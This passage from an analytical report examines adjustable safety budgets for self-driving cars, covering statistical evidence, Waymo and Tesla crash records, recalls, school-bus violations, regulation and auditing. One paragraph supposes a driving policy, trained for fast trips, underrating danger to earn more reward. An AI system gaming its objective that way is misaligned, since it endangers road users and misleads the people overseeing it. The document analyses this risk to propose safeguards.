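| Fixed cautious forecast | 100% | 9.60 s | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Fixed bold forecast | 56.8% | 4.80 s | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s | 100% | 24.67 s |
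| Δ = 1% | not given | not given | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

With the tight bound, the car made the left turn safely but took almost twice as long as the planner that always assumed the other car would yield. As Huang and colleagues loosened the bound, the car took less time to turn but collided more often. At a bound of 100%, it behaved like the planner that assumed the other car would yield.

A looser bound permits some extra collisions, but Huang and colleagues also blame errors in the forecasts, which identified the other driver's manoeuvre correctly in 96.19% of cases. Most of the errors involved cars that kept going but appeared to be slowing down. A tight bound gives some protection because the program seldom makes this mistake with great confidence, but a loose bound lets the car act on weaker evidence.

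Suppose the program estimates a 2% probability that an approaching car will keep going, in which case turning would cause a collision. With a bound of 5%, the self-driving car turns. If 10% of the cars that look like this actually keep going, the real risk is twice the bound, even though the planner calculated correctly. The planner limits only the risk that its model estimates, which can differ from the real risk. A company can test the model separately by collecting every case where it forecast 2% and counting how many of those cars kept going.

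The model also leaves out some risks. Huang and colleagues assume perfect perception. To save computing time, their program treats any possibility with a probability below 1 in 10,000 as impossible, which removes about 90% of possibilities. Ten possibilities just under that threshold would add up to almost 0.1%, the entire tight bound. In the lane-change test, the planner planned only two manoeuvres ahead because that already took 0.191 of the 0.2 seconds available with three other cars, so a collision at the third manoeuvre doesn't count towards the risk of the current plan.

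### How policy failures and perception failures add up

A company can also model the whole car, including its failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes driving as a random sequence of eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. The rates of moving between most states come from recordings of human drivers. In the model, the car can crash only while it should be braking, either because perception detects the hazard too late or because the policy responds badly. Crashes above 15 metres per second count as serious.

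Popov and colleagues calculated the chance of a crash within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. With a perfect policy and perception that overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, the chance was 0.1% for a serious crash and 0.12% for a minor one. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2% for a serious crash and just over 2% for a minor one. A policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ brought the total well below 1%. They conclude that the driving policy, in which they include any safety monitor, affects safety most.

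Two problems weaken the comparison. The stated difference is two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of 12 for serious crashes and about 17 for minor ones. The two inputs also have different units, since perception failure is a probability per hazard and policy failure is a rate over time.

A bigger problem is that overlooked hazards very rarely cause crashes in the model. If the car meets one hazard a minute, it meets 546,000 in 9,100 hours and overlooks about 546 of them. A total crash probability of 0.22% then means that about 4 in a million overlooked hazards lead to a crash. If 1 in 10,000 did, perception failures alone would give a crash probability of about 5%, more than the worse policy did. The study is good evidence that tiny policy failure rates matter over a year of driving, but its ranking of policy above perception depends on an optimistic assumption about late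 detection.

The result still matters for the calibration test, because a policy that responds wrongly once in 100,000 hours would look flawless in almost any test a company can afford.

### How much clean driving a low limit needs

If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

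After $n$ miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on a car's crash rate is $3/n$ per mile. Showing that a car crashes less than once per million miles therefore takes 3 million miles without a crash, and showing a death rate below 1 per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death. One crash or death in $n$ miles raises the corresponding bound to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

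The same rule applies to simulated runs. The 1,000 left turns without a collision show only that the planner's collision rate was below 0.3%. Huang and colleagues would have needed 3,000 turns without a collision to confirm a bound of 0.1%. In the lane-change test, the car had two collisions in 1,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.63% and confirms the bound of 1% in those simulated conditions.

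A good car can easily fail such a test. If its true crash rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million miles without a crash. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either many more miles or a car far safer than the limit requires.

Each additional setting needs its own evidence. For budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 10 crashes per million trips, the company needs 3 million, 1.5 million, 750,000 and 300,000 crash-free trips respectively, or 5.55 million in total. That gives 95% confidence in each limit separately. Because any of the four tests could mislead the company, it needs more trips, about 8.1 million, to have 95% confidence in all four limits together. Separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists, or for each city, need further evidence.

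### Sharing evidence between settings

The company can reduce this total by assuming that the settings have something in common. The mildest assumption is that raising the budget never makes crashes rarer. A clean record that shows fewer than 4 crashes per million trips at a budget of 4 then also shows fewer than 4 at every lower budget. It doesn't show that there is fewer than 1 crash per million trips at a budget of 1, so the assumption helps least at the strictest setting.

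The company could make the stronger assumption that the crash rate changes smoothly, then test the two ends of the range and estimate the middle. In the left-turn example, this estimate would miss the jump between the settings of 1% and 2%.

The company can also replay recorded drives to compare the manoeuvres the car would have chosen under two settings. If they match for 98% of the distance, those miles provide some evidence about both settings. The other 2% may contain most of the risk, though, because settings differ mainly where the car has to choose between waiting and taking a gap. Those situations need their own tests, which can't rely on recordings because a recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different choice.

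Insurers have a related problem when a fleet with a claims record starts driving under new conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this with credibility weighting, an actuarial method that blends a group's own record with evidence from elsewhere and gives that record more weight as it grows. A company could treat a new risk setting the same way, but someone would still have to judge how relevant the old setting is. Popov and colleagues mention a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with crash-free driving without overstating safety.

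### What Waymo's record on the road shows

Waymo has the strongest public evidence from driverless cars. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, which it must report to the federal regulator, with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also adjusts for crashes that people don't report. Its researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers, including a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles.

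| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The count is small, but even the upper end of its confidence interval, about nine, is far below 58. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

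Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that has not yet been peer reviewed, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The federal reports include many trivial contacts, so the researchers read the description of each crash and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

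The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. For cyclists, three crashes gave a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high, so this isn't evidence either way. With more than five times the miles, Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. The study's sample was also too small to settle the question about deaths. Human drivers in the study had one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without one, as Waymo did.

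Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes the police would have heard about is subjective. They checked their judgement against mentions of the police in the reports, which appear in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones. Applied to their totals for all companies, these percentages give about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they had counted, although they conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, about 83 of them involved the police, and the rate is still 59% lower than the human one, instead of 68%. This is only a rough check, because an officer at the scene doesn't always file a report.

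*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) identifies another bias, which affects comparisons of injuries. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes Jang studied were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. They can't explain why the crashes are rarer, and Waymo's airbag figures, which don't depend on passengers, show as large a reduction as its injury figures.

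Jang also warns that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. A language model that coded these descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same descriptions.

These results compare Waymo's cars with the average human driver, not a careful one. Teoh and colleagues point out that the results may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo hasn't yet driven.

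### Why this record doesn't show the trade-off curve

Waymo's figures describe the safety of its cars only as the company chose to run them. They don't measure reward, because they leave out how long trips took and how often the cars waited unnecessarily. A slightly bolder policy might save a minute per trip with hardly any more crashes, or with twice as many. The figures can't show which, or whether some other policy would be both faster and safer.

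The data point is also an average over several years of software releases, which Waymo says it pools because dividing the miles among them would leave too little statistical power to compare them. Comparing cities doesn't add points to the curve either. The cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the streets and traffic differ, so these rates don't show how changing the safety setting would affect crashes in either city.

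To measure the curve on the road, a company would have to run the same software at two settings in the same city. Suppose the usual setting has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a bolder setting has twice that rate. The company would need to drive about 35 million miles at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 640 million miles at each setting, more than twice the distance Waymo has driven in total. Some of the people injured in such an experiment would be pedestrians and other drivers who had not agreed to take part.

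### Simulation and near misses as substitutes

Most of the evidence for the curve will have to come from simulation, which can run the same traffic at every setting without hurting anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) puts the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, into simulated everyday traffic and estimates 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware in simulation and on a track and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, which they put at about 1,000 times the human rate. The two crash rates are fairly close, and much of the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 comes from the human figure each paper used. Both results make it clear that this software isn't ready for public roads. But their agreement doesn't show that either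 method would correctly predict a rate of one crash per million miles, which is thousands of times lower.

A company with a fleet can check its simulator by predicting the rate of each type of crash at the setting its cars already use, then comparing those predictions with the actual rates on the road. A good match at that setting may not carry over to others. If the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, they will prevent some crashes that the car's bold decisions would cause on the road. This hardly matters at a cautious setting, but at a bold one the simulator would miss many crashes, so the measured curve would look flatter than the real one.

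Testing the software on reconstructions of real crashes avoids having to invent the traffic. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for situations in which people die today, but they don't cover crashes that only an automated car would cause.

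The other substitute is to count minor events. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often these events occur. Some of the collisions in that data were simulated.

It is harder to establish how well minor events predict severe ones, but Waymo's current figures allow a rough check. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected from human drivers is serious or fatal. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would include about ten serious or fatal ones, but the company reports about three. This is probably because nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and it has almost eliminated injuries from intersection crashes, which tend to be more violent.

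In this case the human ratio overestimated the harm. It could underestimate the harm from a bolder setting that turned across traffic more often, because the extra crashes would happen at intersections. A company that monitors minor events should therefore estimate the ratio separately for each setting, starting in simulation, and count the events by crash type.

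## Putting an adjustable risk setting on the road, and overseeing it

If a driving policy takes its safety budget as an input, the car's level of risk can be changed without retraining the policy. Engineers could fix the setting before release, a fleet operator could vary it by place or weather, the car could adjust it while driving, a passenger could choose it, or a regulator could impose it. Whoever controls the setting, much of the risk falls on people who have no say in how it is set.

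Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bolder setting raises crashes from 1 to 4 per million trips. The average crash does $500,000 of harm, and the passenger bears a fifth of that. The bolder setting then adds $0.30 of expected harm per trip for the passenger and $1.20 for everyone else. A passenger who would pay $0.80 to arrive sooner will choose it, although it adds $1.50 of expected harm in total.

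Competition makes this worse. If one robotaxi company attracts passengers with a riskier setting that gets them there sooner, a rival can win them back by raising its own. Neither company then has an advantage, and pedestrians face four times as many crashes. A company that caps its own setting loses rides to one that doesn't, so a cap works best if it applies to every company in the city.

### Settings that the company chooses

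If engineers fix the setting before release, the company can test exactly the behaviour it puts on the road. But the same setting then applies on both an empty avenue and a street full of children, and outsiders may not learn when it changes.

Waymo made a change of this kind in San Francisco. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told her that this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One man noticed the difference when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Bindley added in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo said it had not set out to make the cars bend the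 rules.

Waymo has good reasons for the change, since a hesitant car can block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it. But the company doesn't appear to have published crash rates from before and after the change, so a pedestrian in San Francisco could tell that the cars drove differently but not whether they crashed more or less often.

A fleet operator can do better by varying the risk setting with conditions. Waymo already does something similar when it restricts where its cars may go. After discovering that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, while engineers were still working on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in a recall over cars that might enter closed construction zones, according to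 NHTSA.

A risk setting could allow finer adjustments. On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

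Hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so a car that began braking at the same spot would have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough calculation from Waymo's own figures, made with hindsight. Still, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than four seconds over 200 metres, and an operator could reasonably require it outside every school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intended its cars to behave in school zones at those hours.

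If the setting varies by place, a company could use the bold setting where residents are least likely to complain. The safeguard is to record the setting for every street and hour, and to report injuries by neighbourhood as well as for the whole city.

### A car that adjusts its own setting

The car often has the most recent information, because it can detect fog or a parked van blocking its view before anyone at the company knows about them. But it has to recognise a danger before it can drive more cautiously. If its cameras miss the flashing sign at a school, it keeps its ordinary setting when it should have switched to a more cautious one.

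If training rewards the policy for fast trips and the policy also judges how dangerous the conditions are, the policy can earn more reward by underrating the danger. The company should therefore keep the choice of budget out of the part that training optimises for speed. A sensible rule lets the car lower its budget but never raise it above the operator's value. When the car can't tell what the conditions are, it should use the lower setting, since a false alarm usually delays the trip by only a few seconds.

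### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla has let drivers choose how boldly its Full Self-Driving software drives, though a human driver must supervise it. According to CarExpert, the "Assertive" profile followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often, and Insurance Journal (2022) reported that drivers had to opt in. The profile also included the "rolling stop", in which the car passed a stop sign without fully stopping.

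Tesla listed the conditions for using its rolling-stop function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to enable the function. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or below, with enough visibility and without detecting any relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla released the function in October 2020 and met NHTSA about it twice in January 2022. Tesla then recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function, although it knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused.

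The conditions, though they look careful, can't protect a pedestrian the cameras have missed. A full stop gives the car time to check again and the pedestrian time to react. The recall also shows that US regulators can act against a driving style without waiting for crashes, and that a function can be a defect even if the driver chose to turn it on.

Tesla removed the rolling-stop function remotely and told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that they didn't need a service appointment. Remote updates would also let a manufacturer make thousands of cars drive less cautiously overnight.

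Problems continued after the rolling-stop recall. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas because the software could behave unsafely at intersections, for instance by not coming to a complete stop, and didn't always obey speed limits. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas had reportedly broken traffic laws while using the software. *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* (Condon and Ott, 2025) reported nearly two dozen injuries in those incidents.

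Days later, Tesla released a profile called "Mad Max". SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the release note, which described "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. Some drivers reported that the new profile exceeded posted speed limits. Reuters reported in *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information and said the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws.

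All these profiles set speed, following distance or driving manners. Tesla doesn't appear to have published a measured crash rate for any of them, so a driver who selects "Mad Max" can't know whether it raises the risk of a crash by 5% or doubles it. Even the profiles' ranking by crash risk is uncertain, because a faster profile that kept a longer distance could cause fewer crashes than a slower one that followed closely.

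### A robotaxi with no driver to blame

The same question applies to Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and it opened a case on October 9. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, including the Model Y and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The resume lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

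The size of the fleet is uncertain. Independent counts in June found only a few dozen active cars, and Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that NHTSA may have used the number Tesla certified with Texas. The petition can't show how often the cars speed, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times they have passed a school.

The claim remains an allegation. NHTSA hadn't decided whether to grant the petition when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) appeared on October 19, and it has until about January 21, 2027 to do so. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation, which could lead to a recall. Otherwise, it will close the file without penalising Tesla.

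Infobae, citing the website Electrek, notes that a driver who selects "Mad Max" remains responsible for the car, but Tesla's system alone determines how fast a robotaxi passes a school. If the allegation is true, Tesla can't say that a driver chose the speed.

### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

Waymo's cars in other cities began passing stopped school buses in September 2025, around the time people in San Francisco were noticing the more assertive driving. Nobody appears to have shown a connection. Futurism's *Straight Bussin* describes both without claiming that one caused the other, and Bindley's article doesn't mention school buses.

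Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

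The features for getting out of the way already existed, but combined with a new prediction method they produced an illegal manoeuvre. Similarly, the car behind the slow vehicle began to overtake when the traffic changed, even though its reward weight stayed the same. An inspector who had read only Waymo's list of priorities would have found nothing new in the August release.

The first known case occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company had installed a fix on every car by November 17. On December 2, its Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

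In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman calls this explanation incomplete. In many of the videos, the car never visibly stopped or slowed, so it can't have stopped first and then moved to clear the way. He speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end learning, in which a neural network handles everything from sensor data to driving, but he has no direct evidence for this.

In a case with a different cause, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB is still investigating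 this and similar incidents.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives the number of cars as 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. If most violations came after the fix, the August release probably wasn't the only cause. The timing doesn't show that assertive driving was the cause, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA is still trying to identify what went wrong.

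Koopman also argues that Waymo did much worse than human drivers. He compares 24 violations by about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rate of roughly 1% for human drivers. This comparison is too harsh, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If it drives five times as far, the gap falls from about twelvefold to a little over twofold. His stronger evidence is that about 98% of the drivers Austin ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket, while Waymo's fleet kept repeating the offence.

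### Settings that a regulator imposes

Regulators can protect people outside the car, and a limit that applies to every company removes the pressure to match a rival that accepts more risk. So far, regulators have mostly controlled where the cars drive. In November 2026, after Waymos had repeatedly entered active construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

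A ban is easy to enforce, but it can move risk elsewhere. Some trips that used to take the freeway will go through streets with pedestrians and cyclists. A regulator also usually knows less about the software than the company does, and tends to act only after something has gone wrong.

School districts have even less power. Those in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while buses were picking up and dropping off children. In Austin, the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept driving. Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as a situation its cars couldn't yet handle, and avoided bus routes at those hours. That would have been practical, since school districts publish their stops and times, and Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

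If the safety budget is adjustable, a regulator could ask for a lower risk limit near schools and let the service continue. This works only if the car is known to keep to its limits. When a company has already announced a fix and the violations have continued, keeping the cars away is the better choice.

### Ceilings, defaults and changes during a trip

Several parties can share control if they have different powers. A regulator or an independent safety board sets a maximum risk setting that the software can't exceed. The operator chooses a value at or below that maximum for each place and time, and the passenger may choose only values up to the operator's. The car can lower the setting further when its sensors detect trouble.

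The default setting should be cautious because many passengers will never change it. The car should return to the default at the start of each trip so that nobody inherits the previous passenger's choice.

Changes during a trip need their own rules, especially if the budget covers the whole trip. Suppose the budget is 4 crashes per million trips, and the predicted risk so far is 2 in a million when the passenger, who is late, switches to 10. If the software starts again with a full budget, the trip's total predicted risk can reach 12 in a million, which is more than any setting allows. A passenger who switched back and forth could keep resetting the budget.

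In the opposite case, the car starts with a budget of 10, has used 5 by the midpoint, and the passenger switches to 4. If the new limit covers the whole trip, the remaining budget is −1, and no manoeuvre can meet it. A proportional rule avoids both problems:

$$\beta_{\text{rest}}=\beta_{\text{new}}\times\frac{\text{distance left}}{\text{length of trip}}$$

The nervous passenger's car then has 2 left for the second half, and the late passenger's car has 5, for a total of 7. The rule isn't perfect, because the hardest junction may still be ahead, but it stops anyone from gaining extra risk by switching.

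The car should also finish its current manoeuvre before applying a new setting. If a passenger asks for more caution while the car is in the oncoming lane, braking at once could be the most dangerous response.

### What a stated budget changes for an overseer

An overseer can compare a budget of 4 crashes per million trips with a legal limit, test whether the car stays within the budget, and check the test result against the fleet's injuries, but can't do any of this with a reward weight.

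A single budget still doesn't explain why the car made a particular choice. For example, Ludwick told Bindley that a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck may cross a double yellow line, because it also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A weighted reward balances these two rules with one number, which an outsider would struggle to find. Under Wongpiromsarn's approach, a regulator could write ranked rules for judging a drive afterwards, and the developer would adapt them for planning. An auditor could then trace the manoeuvre to the rule that took priority.

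Such a ranking would have made it easier to ask Waymo why getting out of a bus's way could outrank stopping for it. But the ranking wouldn't have shown that the new prediction method would make the two rules conflict, so the auditor still needs tests of the whole car.

When a car's risk setting is adjustable, approving its policy at one setting doesn't cover how it drives at the others. A car that passed its tests at a budget of 2 may, at 8, take gaps in traffic that no inspector has seen it take, so raising the budget to 8 has the same effect on the street as installing new software. If a company offers three passenger settings, uses four operator settings for different districts and has separate rules for dry and wet roads, its cars can drive in 24 different ways.

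Inspectors don't need to approve each of the 24 combinations. If the law sets one limit for all of them, the company can rely mainly on tests of the least cautious combination. It should also test the most cautious one, in case the car stops so often in live lanes that it causes crashes.

### How the law treats a changed setting

The main legal systems differ in when an overseer gets involved:

| | US defect law | UN and EU type approval | UK authorisation |
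|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | An authority approves the vehicle type | The government authorises the vehicle and its self-driving features |
| Software change | No advance approval; a safety defect leads to a recall | The manufacturer needs further approval if the change affects an approved system | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
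| In service | Manufacturers report certain crashes; the regulator investigates defects | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety problems | Companies supply data, and the government monitors safety |
| A mode the user selects | Can be a defect even if the driver turned it on | The automated car must obey traffic rules in every mode | The car must drive safely and legally by itself |

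NHTSA doesn't approve vehicle systems in advance (Profit by Pakistan Today, *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane*, 2025). Federal oversight mostly begins when crashes, complaints or videos suggest a defect. Under federal law, a US company could therefore raise its fleet's budget from 4 to 8 without seeking approval. A state can be stricter, as California was about freeways.

An investigation can take long enough for a company to change a risk setting many times. NHTSA spent about a year and a half on the first stage of its investigation into how Tesla's software handles fog and glare before moving to the second, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. By then, the failures had occurred both before and after software updates.

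Federal crash reporting is faster. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. But the cars that passed school buses didn't hit anyone, so crash reports couldn't reveal the pattern. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency opened its school-bus investigation after a media report, and much of the later evidence came from cameras on Austin's buses. Companies that operate adjustable cars should therefore have to report serious rule violations as well as crashes.

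For type approval, UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates requires the manufacturer to assess whether each update affects an approved system. Its definition of an update includes a change to configuration parameters. An operator that sends a new safety budget to its fleet would therefore probably be making an update. A passenger who switches modes installs nothing, so the original approval has to cover every mode a passenger can select. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles also require the car to obey local traffic law, so a mode that exceeds the speed limit near schools should fail approval, regardless of who selects it.

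The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties each authorisation to particular features, places and circumstances. An operator that wanted to use a higher-risk setting in a new district might need the government to change the authorisation first. The Act also requires the car to have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence, which is close to a safety budget. It doesn't define that risk as a number, and the full scheme isn't due to start until 2027, so nobody yet knows how the government will treat a car with several risk settings.

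### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor first needs to know which harms the company counts toward the safety budget, over what distance, and for whom. If the budget covers only collisions, for example, driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone uses none of it.

The second is the permitted range, with the ceiling, the default and a list of who can change what. The auditor should try to exceed the ceiling from the passenger's screen, the operator's console and a remote update, because a limit stated only in a manual doesn't prevent anyone from exceeding it.

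The company should also hand over the measured curve from its calibration test, with the uncertainty at each setting and the software version used. When it installs a new version, it has to remeasure at least part of the curve. Waymo's August release shows why, since it changed behaviour around school buses though no one intended to change the driving style there.

A change log should record the setting's old and new values, the time and place, the software version, the reason, and who made the change. Every crash report should include the setting in use at the moment of impact. An auditor could then check whether injuries increase after the setting is raised, or whether one neighbourhood gets riskier settings more often than another.

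Finally, the company should name one person who approves the range and can lower it. Waymo's recall report describes decisions by its Field Safety Committee and its Safety Board but doesn't name anybody. Committees bring in several kinds of expertise, but an overseer needs someone who can't say that another group made the decision. Under a related provision of the UK Act, an individual nominated by the company can be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information or gives safety information that is false.

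### Gaming, secrecy and false precision

A company under pressure to meet a budget may find ways to improve its measured results without driving more safely. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman suspects that many more violations go unseen where buses have no cameras. A budget based on citations would reward a company for driving where buses lack them.

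An adjustable setting also makes it easy to cheat on a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A robotaxi company could lower the budget whenever an inspector was on board. Auditors should take a random sample of ordinary trips from the log and compare the driving with what they saw on the test track. They can also use evidence that the company doesn't control, such as bus cameras, insurance claims and hospital records.

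Companies will object that an audit exposes trade secrets. Tesla told NHTSA that its answers about the Texas robotaxi programme were confidential business information. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation into fog and glare were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

A company can reasonably keep its full trade-off curve from competitors, since it would show them how good the company's software is. The regulator can see the whole curve in confidence, while the public gets the cost definition, the ceiling, and the number of injuries at each setting. A rival can't use a crash rate to copy a neural network, and people who share the road with these cars have a stronger claim to this information than the company has to secrecy.

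The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Suppose a company runs its cars for a million trips at a budget of 4 and records 3 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then 0.6 to 8.8 crashes per million trips. A dial with separate positions for 3, 4 and 5 would offer distinctions that nobody could verify on the road.

The company can respond by offering two or three settings with widely different risk levels, and by showing passengers a tested upper bound on risk instead of a target. It shouldn't replace the numbers with names, because a name like "Mad Max" is no more accurate than "4 crashes per million trips" and an auditor can't check it.

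### Who answers for the mode a passenger chose

A company could use the setting to shift blame. After a crash, it might point out that the passenger had chosen the fast mode and accepted the terms on the screen.

The argument has some force when a trained driver supervises the car and can brake. NHTSA took this position when it described the human behind the wheel as fully responsible in "Mad Max" mode. Even then, the manufacturer still bears some responsibility, as the rolling-stop recall shows. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* quotes the insurance broker Gallagher as calling the name "the language of a nuclear verdict", meaning an enormous jury award. A company that gives a mode such a name will find it hard to tell a jury that it expected restrained driving.

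The argument fails for a robotaxi, because the passenger sits in the back, can't judge the gap in the oncoming traffic, and usually can't refuse a manoeuvre that the car has begun. The company decided which modes to offer, and only it could measure their risk, so it should be responsible for everything the car does within the range it approved. The passenger should be responsible only for going outside that range, for example by tampering with the software.

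A passenger who picks the boldest setting to save two minutes still exposes other people to more risk. A surcharge would make passengers consider that harm. In the example at the start of the section, a surcharge of $1.20 per trip would deter the passenger who valued the time saved at $0.80 from choosing the bold setting. The company would have to pay the money into a fund for injured road users, because otherwise it would profit from every passenger who chose more risk. A surcharge can't replace the ceiling, because passengers shouldn't be able to buy reckless driving that endangers pedestrians.
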